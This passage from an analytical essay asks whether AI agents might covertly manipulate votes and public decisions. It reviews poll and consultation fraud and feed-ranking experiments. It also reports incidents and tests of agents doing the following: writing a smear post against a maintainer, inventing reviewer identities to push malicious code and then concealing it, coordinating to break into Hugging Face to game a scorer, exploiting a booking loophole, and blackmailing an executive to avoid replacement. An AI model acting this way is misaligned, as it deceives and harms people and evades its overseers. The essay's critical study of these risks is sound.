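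*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that AI disinformation still isn't disrupting elections, because voters are "quite discerning" about what they read. The lack of disruption fits the record, but the explanation is doubtful, since participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were very poor at noticing false claims. The advertisements may have failed because many were absurd, and the foreign posts because hardly anyone saw them.

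However, nobody can tell from an election result what effect AI had. The Republicans who used these advertisements might have lost by more without them, and in a landslide, a shift of half a point changes few results. Defences may also have helped. Myers's *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic set up "war rooms" to look for misuse of their chatbots. In mid-October, X said it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts with suspected links to Russian, Iranian and Chinese campaigns, according to Steinfeld's *Welche Rolle spielen Desinformationen vor den US-Midterms?*. Researchers told CNA that they depend on social media companies for the data that would reveal such operations, and that some may not have come to light yet.

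There is even less evidence on swarms. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found "no clear evidence" in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Two of the researchers also worked on the earlier warning in *Science*, so they already took the threat seriously. They expect people and AI systems to run such operations together first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms. Swarms that revise their own goals are the kind closest to an agent with an ulterior goal, and the researchers treat these as speculative.

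A campaign could also affect people it never reaches directly. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but that minority includes many of the journalists, politicians and religious leaders whom others listen to. If a swarm makes these leaders and journalists believe that a view is popular, they may repeat it on the radio without knowing where it came from. A count of the people who saw the original posts would then understate the campaign's reach.

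### Decisions with fewer voters or weaker checks

A smaller electorate is cheaper to influence but not necessarily easier. Suppose 20,000 people vote in a party primary and one candidate leads by 200 votes. The rival needs 101 of the leader's voters to switch, which would cost $5,000 to $7,500 at Chen's prices. But the advertisement would also reach fewer people, and 57% of those who talked to the chatbot would still have to switch. An agent gains more from targeting decisions with few voters when those voters have weaker loyalties, when it can reach a larger share of them, or when nobody checks who is taking part.

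Primaries meet the first condition, because all the candidates belong to the same party. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact could persuade voters in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels give them less guidance.

This doesn't make every local vote easy to win. Residents may hold firm views about having an industrial site next door even when they have no party line to follow. In November 2026, several US communities voted on restricting data centres, a close parallel to the town's vote on its bottling plant. The vast majority of the restrictions passed, including 21 in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that in the candidate races, political groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

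Opinion polls are much easier to manipulate, because an agent can answer them itself. In a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated participants. He calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election. So few are needed because polls have small samples. If 490 people in a poll of 1,000 choose one candidate and 470 the other, adding 21 invented respondents would reverse the lead.

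Donors, candidates and councils act on polls, so a false poll can influence them even though it doesn't change any votes by itself. The bottling agent could use one to convince the council that residents want the second line, or to discourage opponents from campaigning. In the voter game that Stewart and colleagues ran, about half of the players changed sides when the other party seemed about to win.

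Public consultations have the same weakness, and people have already exploited it. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. One college student sent 7.7 million of them in support of the rule, and a campaign funded by broadband companies sent about 8.5 million against it. The commission repealed the rule, as its chairman had planned, so the fake comments probably didn't change the outcome.

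Those comments relied on simple software and often repeated the same text, which helped reveal that they were fake. Language models can word each comment differently. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a model that is primitive by today's standards to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments submitted, and people he tested did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from real ones. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments.

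Officials can limit the damage by judging the arguments in a consultation instead of counting the comments, since an argument is no stronger when a thousand invented residents repeat it. This doesn't work for a poll, which has to count responses, so pollsters have to verify that each respondent is a real person.

A few large funds may hold enough shares to decide a shareholder vote, so an agent may need to reach only a few voters. In 2021, the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil but won three seats on its board by persuading several of the biggest shareholders. An agent could write to these funds for almost nothing. But their staff vote on such matters professionally, expect lobbying and can ask who is behind a message, so they should be harder to deceive than a distracted resident.

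Some online communities have fewer safeguards because their members vote with digital tokens and software carries out the result automatically. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed enough tokens to control a vote at Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, and passed a proposal that sent the project's funds to the attacker. The project lost about $182 million. The attacker did not need to persuade anyone, and the software paid out at once, so members could not hold a second vote. If the rules had counted only tokens that members already held when the proposal appeared, the loan would have given the attacker no votes.

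## Deployed systems and incidents: what has been seen outside the laboratory

People planned the fake comments, the shareholder campaign and the Beanstalk attack. Systems already in use provide some evidence of what happens when nobody plans to sway a decision. Social media feeds provide evidence about effect and persistence. For discovery and choice, the relevant evidence comes from incidents in which agents deceived or pressured people without being told to.

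### Facebook's ranking change and the parties that adapted to it

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in users' News Feeds to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes the points used in the ranking. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on how the people involved knew each other.

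Suppose a post about a new playground gets 500 likes, while a post that calls the mayor a liar gets 20 long, angry comments. Leaving out the multipliers, the playground post scores 500 points and the post about the mayor scores 600. The formula favours posts that people argue about, even though it has no term for politics or anger.

In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and that the team blamed Facebook's new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. According to other documents, some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. Polish parties also described a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post report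 on an April 2019 document, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021).

If the parties were right, the ranking system affected politics without having to persuade any voters. It only changed how much attention each kind of message received. People in the parties worked out which kinds did well and chose to adapt.

This evidence, though, is testimony rather than measurement. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own posts, and a party that campaigns negatively has a motive to blame Facebook. Insults and threats on Spanish pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes an outside study of US party pages, whose researchers said they couldn't establish what caused the change they observed without seeing the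 algorithm. A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. That is a fair point about how the divisions began, but the parties had complained that the algorithm made matters worse.

The documents are better evidence on the problem's persistence, because they record the company's own decisions. Facebook's data scientists had identified the problem by 2019 and proposed fixes. In spring 2020, the company reduced the boost its formula gave to civic and health posts that it predicted people would keep passing on. Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions measure. Facebook did not announce until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political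 posts.

People therefore knew about the side effect and could have corrected it, but doing so would have lowered the number they were trying to raise. The bottling company would face the same conflict if it learned that its agent was dividing the town while output was still rising.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments can separate a feed's effect from everything else that happens in politics. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several during the 2020 US election. They reduced reshared posts for some users, showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources, removed political advertisements, or replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes, including polarization. *Opinion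 dynamics* (2025), a survey of research on how opinions spread, also reports that cutting reshares or like-minded sources had no effect on polarized attitudes.

A later experiment on X suggests that switching an algorithm off may be the wrong way to test its effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. This switched the algorithm on for some users, switched it off for others, and left the rest on the feed they already used.

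Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants.

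Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users responded by following conservative activists. Those users still saw the activists' posts in the chronological feed after the researchers switched the algorithm off. The same mechanism could explain why the 2020 experiments on Meta's chronological feed found no effect, because those users had also spent years with an algorithmic feed. If so, switching off a system doesn't undo the influence it has already had.

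Only 24% of the participants used the chronological feed beforehand, and they may differ from other users because they had opted out of X's default. The estimates are also imprecise, and the 4.7-point effect is compatible with anything from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The experiment can't determine whether X's feed favours conservative posts because they hold attention or because the company wants it to. An earlier study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. This makes it more plausible that the bias is a side effect of favouring posts that hold attention, but it doesn't rule out a role for later design choices.

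Other researchers have changed the ranking without removing it. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder, replace or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for 9,386 people around the 2024 US election. Each participant kept their normal feed or received one of five alternatives. These included a feed that favoured posts that appeal to both parties and one that added news from credible sources. The researchers measured affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They also describe a shorter experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved hostile political posts down the feed on X.

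| Experiment | Change to the feed | Political effect |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | chronological order instead of the algorithm | none detected |
| Gauthier, X, 2023 | algorithm switched on | issue opinions more conservative; no change in polarization |
| Gauthier, X, 2023 | algorithm switched off | none detected |
| Piccardi, X | fewer hostile posts for ten days | gap in warmth between parties 2.1 degrees smaller |
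| Stray, three platforms, 2024–25 | five alternative rankings for six months | gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

The gap is measured on a 100-degree scale, so both reductions are small. But Stray and colleagues note that the gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so their alternatives offset roughly two and a half years of growth. They found no effect on news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time users spend on a platform.

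These results disagree less than they seem to, because the studies tested different changes. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps the accounts a user already follows, whereas Piccardi and Stray removed or added particular kinds of post. On X, seven weeks of using the algorithmic feed changed people's opinions on issues but not which party they identified with. Such a change would matter more in a referendum than in a contest between parties, although a local vote on a bottling plant may not come up in a national feed. Neither Gauthier nor Stray measured votes.

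These experiments can't test what the Polish and Spanish parties described, because when researchers change one user's feed, politicians still write for the algorithm everybody else has. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted their rankings, partly because the people who write posts would adapt. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found, in a controlled experiment rather than on a live platform, that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarization. So although the null results from 2020 are good evidence that a few months of a different feed doesn't transform a voter, they are only weak evidence that engagement ranking has left politics unchanged.

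### An agent that attacked a maintainer

Feeds provide no evidence on the claim of choice, but some agents have put pressure on people unasked.

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, closed the proposal because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and guarding his territory. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had presented invented details as fact and tried to shame him into accepting the code.

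The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the file that set the agent's personality. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

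The personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down if it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent may have written some of the combative lines itself, because the file included an invitation to edit its own instructions. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

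Nobody can verify the operator's account, and the only public logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Shambaugh, the victim of the attack, made a careful but subjective estimate that there is a 75% chance the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance a human was posing as an AI. His main evidence for autonomy is the speed and breadth of the research, which took place within 59 hours of continuous activity.

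Even if the agent acted alone, it may not have written the post to achieve a goal. The internet contains many angry posts by programmers whose work was rejected, and a model trained on them could produce a similar one without any plan to get its code accepted. The agent later apologised, and Shambaugh knows of no other attacks by it. It also published the attack under its own name, which makes the post public pressure rather than covert influence, so it isn't manipulation in the sense used for the town vote. The pressure did not get the code accepted.

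Removing the manager from decisions may have mattered more than the personality file. The bottling agent could ask its manager about the town vote, but an agent whose operator replies "don't ask me" effectively loses that option.

### Invented reviewers

A second maintainer faced a case much closer to that of the dozen invented neighbours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge to solve on a simulated network and allowed them to use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

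In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. One false account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the change, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's technical report. A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it timed this endorsement to avoid looking coordinated. When someone publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

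The agent's task was to solve a challenge, and the approval was only a step towards that. The agent hid its identity and its purpose, so its conduct fits the definition of manipulation. AISI states that nobody instructed it to deceive and that the deception arose as a by-product of pursuing the task.

Several features of the test made this behaviour more likely. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. AISI says the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

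AISI also can't determine how far the agent understood that the people were real. The agent seems to have chosen its target by mistake, thinking the project was part of the challenge. If it thought the maintainer was a character in a test, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it believed was real. But the maintainer received the same messages either way, and an agent that can't reliably tell a test from the real world is dangerous for that reason alone.

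The counts don't provide a rate that would apply elsewhere. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. One such effort in 43 runs would be about 2%, but AISI says the conditions don't match how companies offer these models to the public.

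The incident also bears on persistence. The unauthorised activity took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI was not monitoring the agents as they worked, so it noticed the activity only when general security monitoring flagged traffic through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

### Agents that studied their scorer

AISI's main case involved one agent with several false identities. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, many agents coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

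They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score. They believed the scorer would read the record of their actions, so they also researched how to alter that record. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own task, because the results would help the others.

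The scorer was software, not a group of voters, but the agents treated the process that judged them as something they could study and change. They also formed a coordinated group without a human organiser, unlike AI swarms as they are usually described. In this test and AISI's, many of the agents that broke the rules could see no permitted way to succeed. The bottling agent is in a similar position once its plant runs at full capacity.

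### Assistants in ordinary use

Breaking into systems was part of the task in those hacking tests. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes a case that began with a more innocent request. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list.

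This assistant worked for a real customer who, according to Axios, hadn't asked it to harm anyone. It exploited a gap in a system's rules in a way that harmed a third party, much as Liu's models exploited gaps in simulated regulations. But it didn't have to deceive or persuade anybody, so the incident is better evidence that agents find loopholes in ordinary use than that they would run a campaign.

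Some evidence also suggests that agents rarely pursue goals of their own. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, memory and computers, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks and try to make them fail. The agents leaked private information, obeyed people who had no authority over them and spread a libel about someone, but they hardly ever started anything themselves. Even an agent that the researchers had told to act autonomously usually asked for detailed instructions.

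The agents in that study mostly caused harm because somebody asked them to, which fits misuse better than an agent pursuing an ulterior goal. They may have been passive partly because the functions that let them wake up and work unprompted often broke down. Shapira and colleagues saw no increase in initiative after fixing these faults. But the study ended in February 2026, and its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, are older than those in the AISI and OpenAI incidents. Its agents also had no demanding target to meet, so they had little reason to look for unusual means.

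### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People have also acted together in the interest of a particular model, or at least of its continued use. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the older model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite another campaign.

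A company made the decision without a vote, but the decision depended on how a large group of users reacted. The campaign therefore shows that collective pressure can determine, for a while, whether a model stays in service. It doesn't show that GPT-4o tried to bring this about. The users had their own reasons to campaign, since they had lost, with almost no warning, something they valued.

Attributing the campaign to the model would require conversations in which GPT-4o urged people to protest without being prompted, or signs that it treated users differently when its withdrawal was at stake. Even a message asking a user to save it would be ambiguous, because a chatbot that tends to agree with people might write that in response to a user saying how much they would miss it.

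Training on user approval could explain the attachment more simply. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was overly flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The incident shows how training on approval can make a model more ingratiating, although people later defended a different version of GPT-4o. People will defend a model they like whether or not it has any representation of its own survival.

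Selection could turn this side effect into a lasting pattern. If companies keep the models whose users protest and retire the rest, the surviving models will tend to be those that people become attached to, much as Krueger's outer loop favoured systems that changed their simulated users. One model staying available for about six more months isn't enough to show that this is happening in the market.

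### Whether these agents went "rogue"

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the common description of such agents in news reports as having gone rogue, because it hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. People built the agents to find weaknesses in software and put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She traces the behaviour to the old problem of reward hacking, and regards people who deliberately equip agents to do harm as the more immediate danger.

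Willison takes a similar view of the AISI case. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled filters attacked real targets. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a system that fulfills a request by means its owner would never have accepted.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, draws a different lesson in the same article. He points out that agents at several companies repeatedly took unauthorised routes when those routes looked useful. He expects this behaviour to be hard to remove, because AI developers have a strong commercial interest in preventing it and still haven't managed to. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised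 me*, calls that attack "a major warning shot".

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents escaped their containment, while AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. In both cases, he says, nobody was monitoring the agents. He also insists that people must take responsibility for agents, because people create them and give them their tasks.

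Mitchell's objection is a good reason not to treat these tests as samples of everyday behaviour. Deceiving people is a standard part of real hacking, so an agent with a hacking task may treat it as a permitted method. Inventing neighbours is not a standard part of production planning, so an agent that deceives a maintainer during a cyber test might never deceive a town on behalf of a bottling plant. Only a test with an ordinary task could show whether it would.

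But the objection doesn't make the scenario less dangerous. The bottling agent would also be doing what its company set it up to do. Mitchell and Hobbhahn mostly disagree about whom to blame and what to fix first. Both accept that agents can reach an assigned goal by means their operators didn't intend, and the choice claim requires only that such means include covert influence on people.

### From one maintainer to a public vote

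None of these incidents involved an election, a referendum or a council vote. The closest case, AISI's, concerned a decision by the maintainers of one software project.

None of these cases involves a public vote, but that would be stronger evidence that agents aren't manipulating votes if somebody were looking in the right places. AISI discovered its case because the agent's traffic set off a security alarm, and Shambaugh learned of his because the agent named him in public. An agent that used a dozen accounts to praise a playground in a town's discussion group would neither set off an alarm nor name anyone. Its operator might also have little reason to investigate, since the agent would be meeting its target.

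The maintainer also had defences that voters lack. He could reject the code on his own, and anyone could find the harmful part, no matter how many fake reviewers praised the change. A member of the public who suspected the code ran it on an isolated system to see what it did. Residents can't test a second bottling line before they vote on it, so they depend more on what their neighbours seem to think.

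## Current tests, and the experiments that would decide the question

The company that built an agent's model can inspect the agent before it writes to residents, who can't do so themselves. The largest AI companies now test new models for manipulation before release, and they also test whether models deceive their operators or evade control. They mostly treat these as separate problems, and neither kind of test covers an agent that sways a town vote to meet an output target.

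### Ratings that assume a human manipulator

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Critical capability levels are thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale.

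Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps this definition and still labels the level exploratory. It lists manipulation under misuse, next to weapons and cyberattacks, so the danger it addresses is a person using a model to manipulate others. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because the company expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That reasoning suits gradual propaganda better than a vote on a fixed date, when a town may have only weeks to notice the manipulation.

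Google covers agents that act on their own separately, under misalignment. A model reaches the relevant level if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. The bottling agent might never come near this level, since it could deceive the whole town while leaving complete logs that its manager doesn't read.

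Google also decides for itself whether its models have reached a level. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the April update but criticises the limited external accountability.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories, and persuasion is not one of them. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

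The new framework divided safety experts, according to Fortune (2025), and some critics objected specifically to the removal of persuasion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted some of the other changes but wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he was "definitely not okay" with this one.

OpenAI returned to manipulation in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. The framework names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives election interference as an example. It defines three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. It says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

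Monitoring is a reasonable response to influence operations, where the damage depends on who uses a model and how many people they reach. It is a weaker response to an agent that manipulates people unasked, because a test before release could measure whether the model tends to do so. Monitoring may also miss such an agent, since staff who watch for customers running political campaigns have little reason to examine an agent that plans production at a bottling plant.

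OpenAI's definition of loss of control doesn't clearly cover the planner either. It includes evading the controls of a developer or user, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Blackmailing the mayor would count as extortion, but inventing a dozen neighbours isn't on the list. Manipulating a town vote would also be unlikely to cause harm on the scale OpenAI describes, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

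xAI makes much the same division. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company assesses harmful manipulation together with weapons and cyberattacks, as a dual-use capability, and treats loss of control separately.

### What governments and researchers ask about

Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its description of manipulation covers the strategic distortion of what people do or believe, including attempts to manipulate large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. That is broader than election campaigns, but the code also treats manipulation and loss of control as separate risks.

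The Act's own ban is narrower. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Whether the bottling agent broke the law could then depend on whether the second line was bad for anyone, as well as how the agent won the vote. Akbulut and colleagues prefer to count manipulation as a harm in itself because it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves. Their approach also makes it possible to test a model before it has hurt anybody.

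The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, was written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It concluded that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that manipulation with AI outside the laboratory is documented but not widespread. It covered loss of control in a separate chapter and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. Part of this is already dated, since later experiments found AI more persuasive than expert debaters, and agents have deceived a real software maintainer during a test.

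Surveys of experts are even less specific. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 79% of AI researchers thought manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends deserved substantial or extreme concern. The question didn't distinguish manipulation by governments from manipulation by autonomous agents. No published survey seems to include a question about how likely an agent is to pursue a goal by manipulating a vote when its operators didn't intend it to, so there is no expert estimate to report.

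### What companies measure before release

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests that are among the most detailed published so far. A study of 610 people in the UK compared Gemini 3 Pro with information cards, as in the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues. The chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The results were far below Google's alert threshold.

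A second test is more relevant to the bottling agent. Google had one chatbot play a user with a decision to make and told Gemini to help, without giving it a side to promote. In this setup, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody had asked for these tactics, but they served no obvious goal of Gemini's, because it gained nothing from either decision. An experiment on agents with something to gain would need to subtract the rate of manipulation that occurs when they have nothing to gain.

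Google also brought in outside testers. One group sent about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and harm to democracy, to see how malicious users might exploit the model. Another looked at what the model did on its own and found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception "in certain limited circumstances". Google thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at evading oversight. The model had passed one of four tests of stealth and three of eleven tests of how well it understood its own situation.

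In one of the stealth tests, an agent answers customer requests and can work faster by breaking the rules. Another system occasionally checks its work and penalises any violations it finds, so an agent scores best by working out when it can safely cheat. A production planner with a busy manager is in a similar position. But passing the test only shows that an agent can cheat undetected when its instructions reward it for cheating.

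This reassurance is also temporary. If a model tends to deceive and is safe only because it deceives badly, each more capable successor needs a new test.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) cautions that behaviour in Google's controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Google's human studies so far have measured conversations, in which the chatbot can't open extra accounts or decide that a vote matters to its work. Google plans to study next how agentic capabilities affect manipulation.

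A sabotage risk report by Anthropic (2025) includes a small evaluation for pro-AI bias in news. A model with this bias could affect political decisions about AI without any human directing it. However, it might have picked up the bias from its training text, so the bias alone wouldn't show that the model had a goal.

### Blackmail in a staged company

The best-known test of what models choose to do is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed 16 models from several developers in fictional offices where each could read and send email. In the main scenario, the model learns from separate messages that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The model's instructions give it a goal that conflicts with the company's new direction, but they don't suggest blackmail.

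Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

The researchers also tested a version without the motive, in which the executive wants to keep the model and the company shares its goal, but the emails about the affair are still there. The models almost never used the emails. The only exception was a run in which Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair to make the executive adopt stricter ethical policies. This comparison is stronger evidence than the 96% figure because it shows that the models responded to what they stood to lose, not just to a compromising email.

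The staged decision differs from a town vote because one man made it and the model threatened him openly, which is coercion rather than covert influence. The researchers deliberately removed milder options and placed the affair where the model was certain to find it. They knew of no such blackmail by a deployed system. In the town, the agent can ask a manager and would have to come up with the idea of false neighbours itself.

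Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had completely avoided blackmail in this test. But it also warned that training on examples close to a test can suppress bad behaviour there without changing it elsewhere. A model that avoids blackmail may still use other kinds of pressure. Mythos 5, which came after Haiku 4.5, invented reviewers to pressure a software maintainer in AISI's cybersecurity test.

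### The chimpanzee objection

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research of this kind, comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim, who seemed to combine signs into sentences. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. Researchers had wanted to find language and had relied on striking anecdotes.

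Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, repeat several of these mistakes. In their view, too many rely on anecdotes, lack a clear hypothesis or a control condition, and describe behaviour with words such as "wants" and "pretends", which assume the intentions the study should establish. A model that blackmails an executive in a melodramatic story may be continuing the story rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

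Later work on a different experiment supports this. The research group Palisade had reported that some models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task, which many people read as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, traced the behavior to instructions that didn't make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the models complied.

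The criticism applies less well to studies with a proper comparison, such as *Agentic Misalignment*, where removing the motive removed nearly all the blackmail. A defender of such tests can also reply that an agent's conduct matters more than how we describe it. If an agent opens fake accounts whenever a vote affects its target, the town has a problem whether the agent wants anything or is only continuing a familiar story about ruthless campaigns.

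That reply is right about the harm, but the cause of the behaviour determines when it will recur. An agent that imitates thrillers may behave well in routine office work, while one that responds to incentives may behave worst there if nobody is checking. A single dramatic scenario can't distinguish between these causes.

### When a model recognises a test

A test measures a model's everyday behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider in its reasoning whether the blackmail scenario was real. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control what the model concluded.

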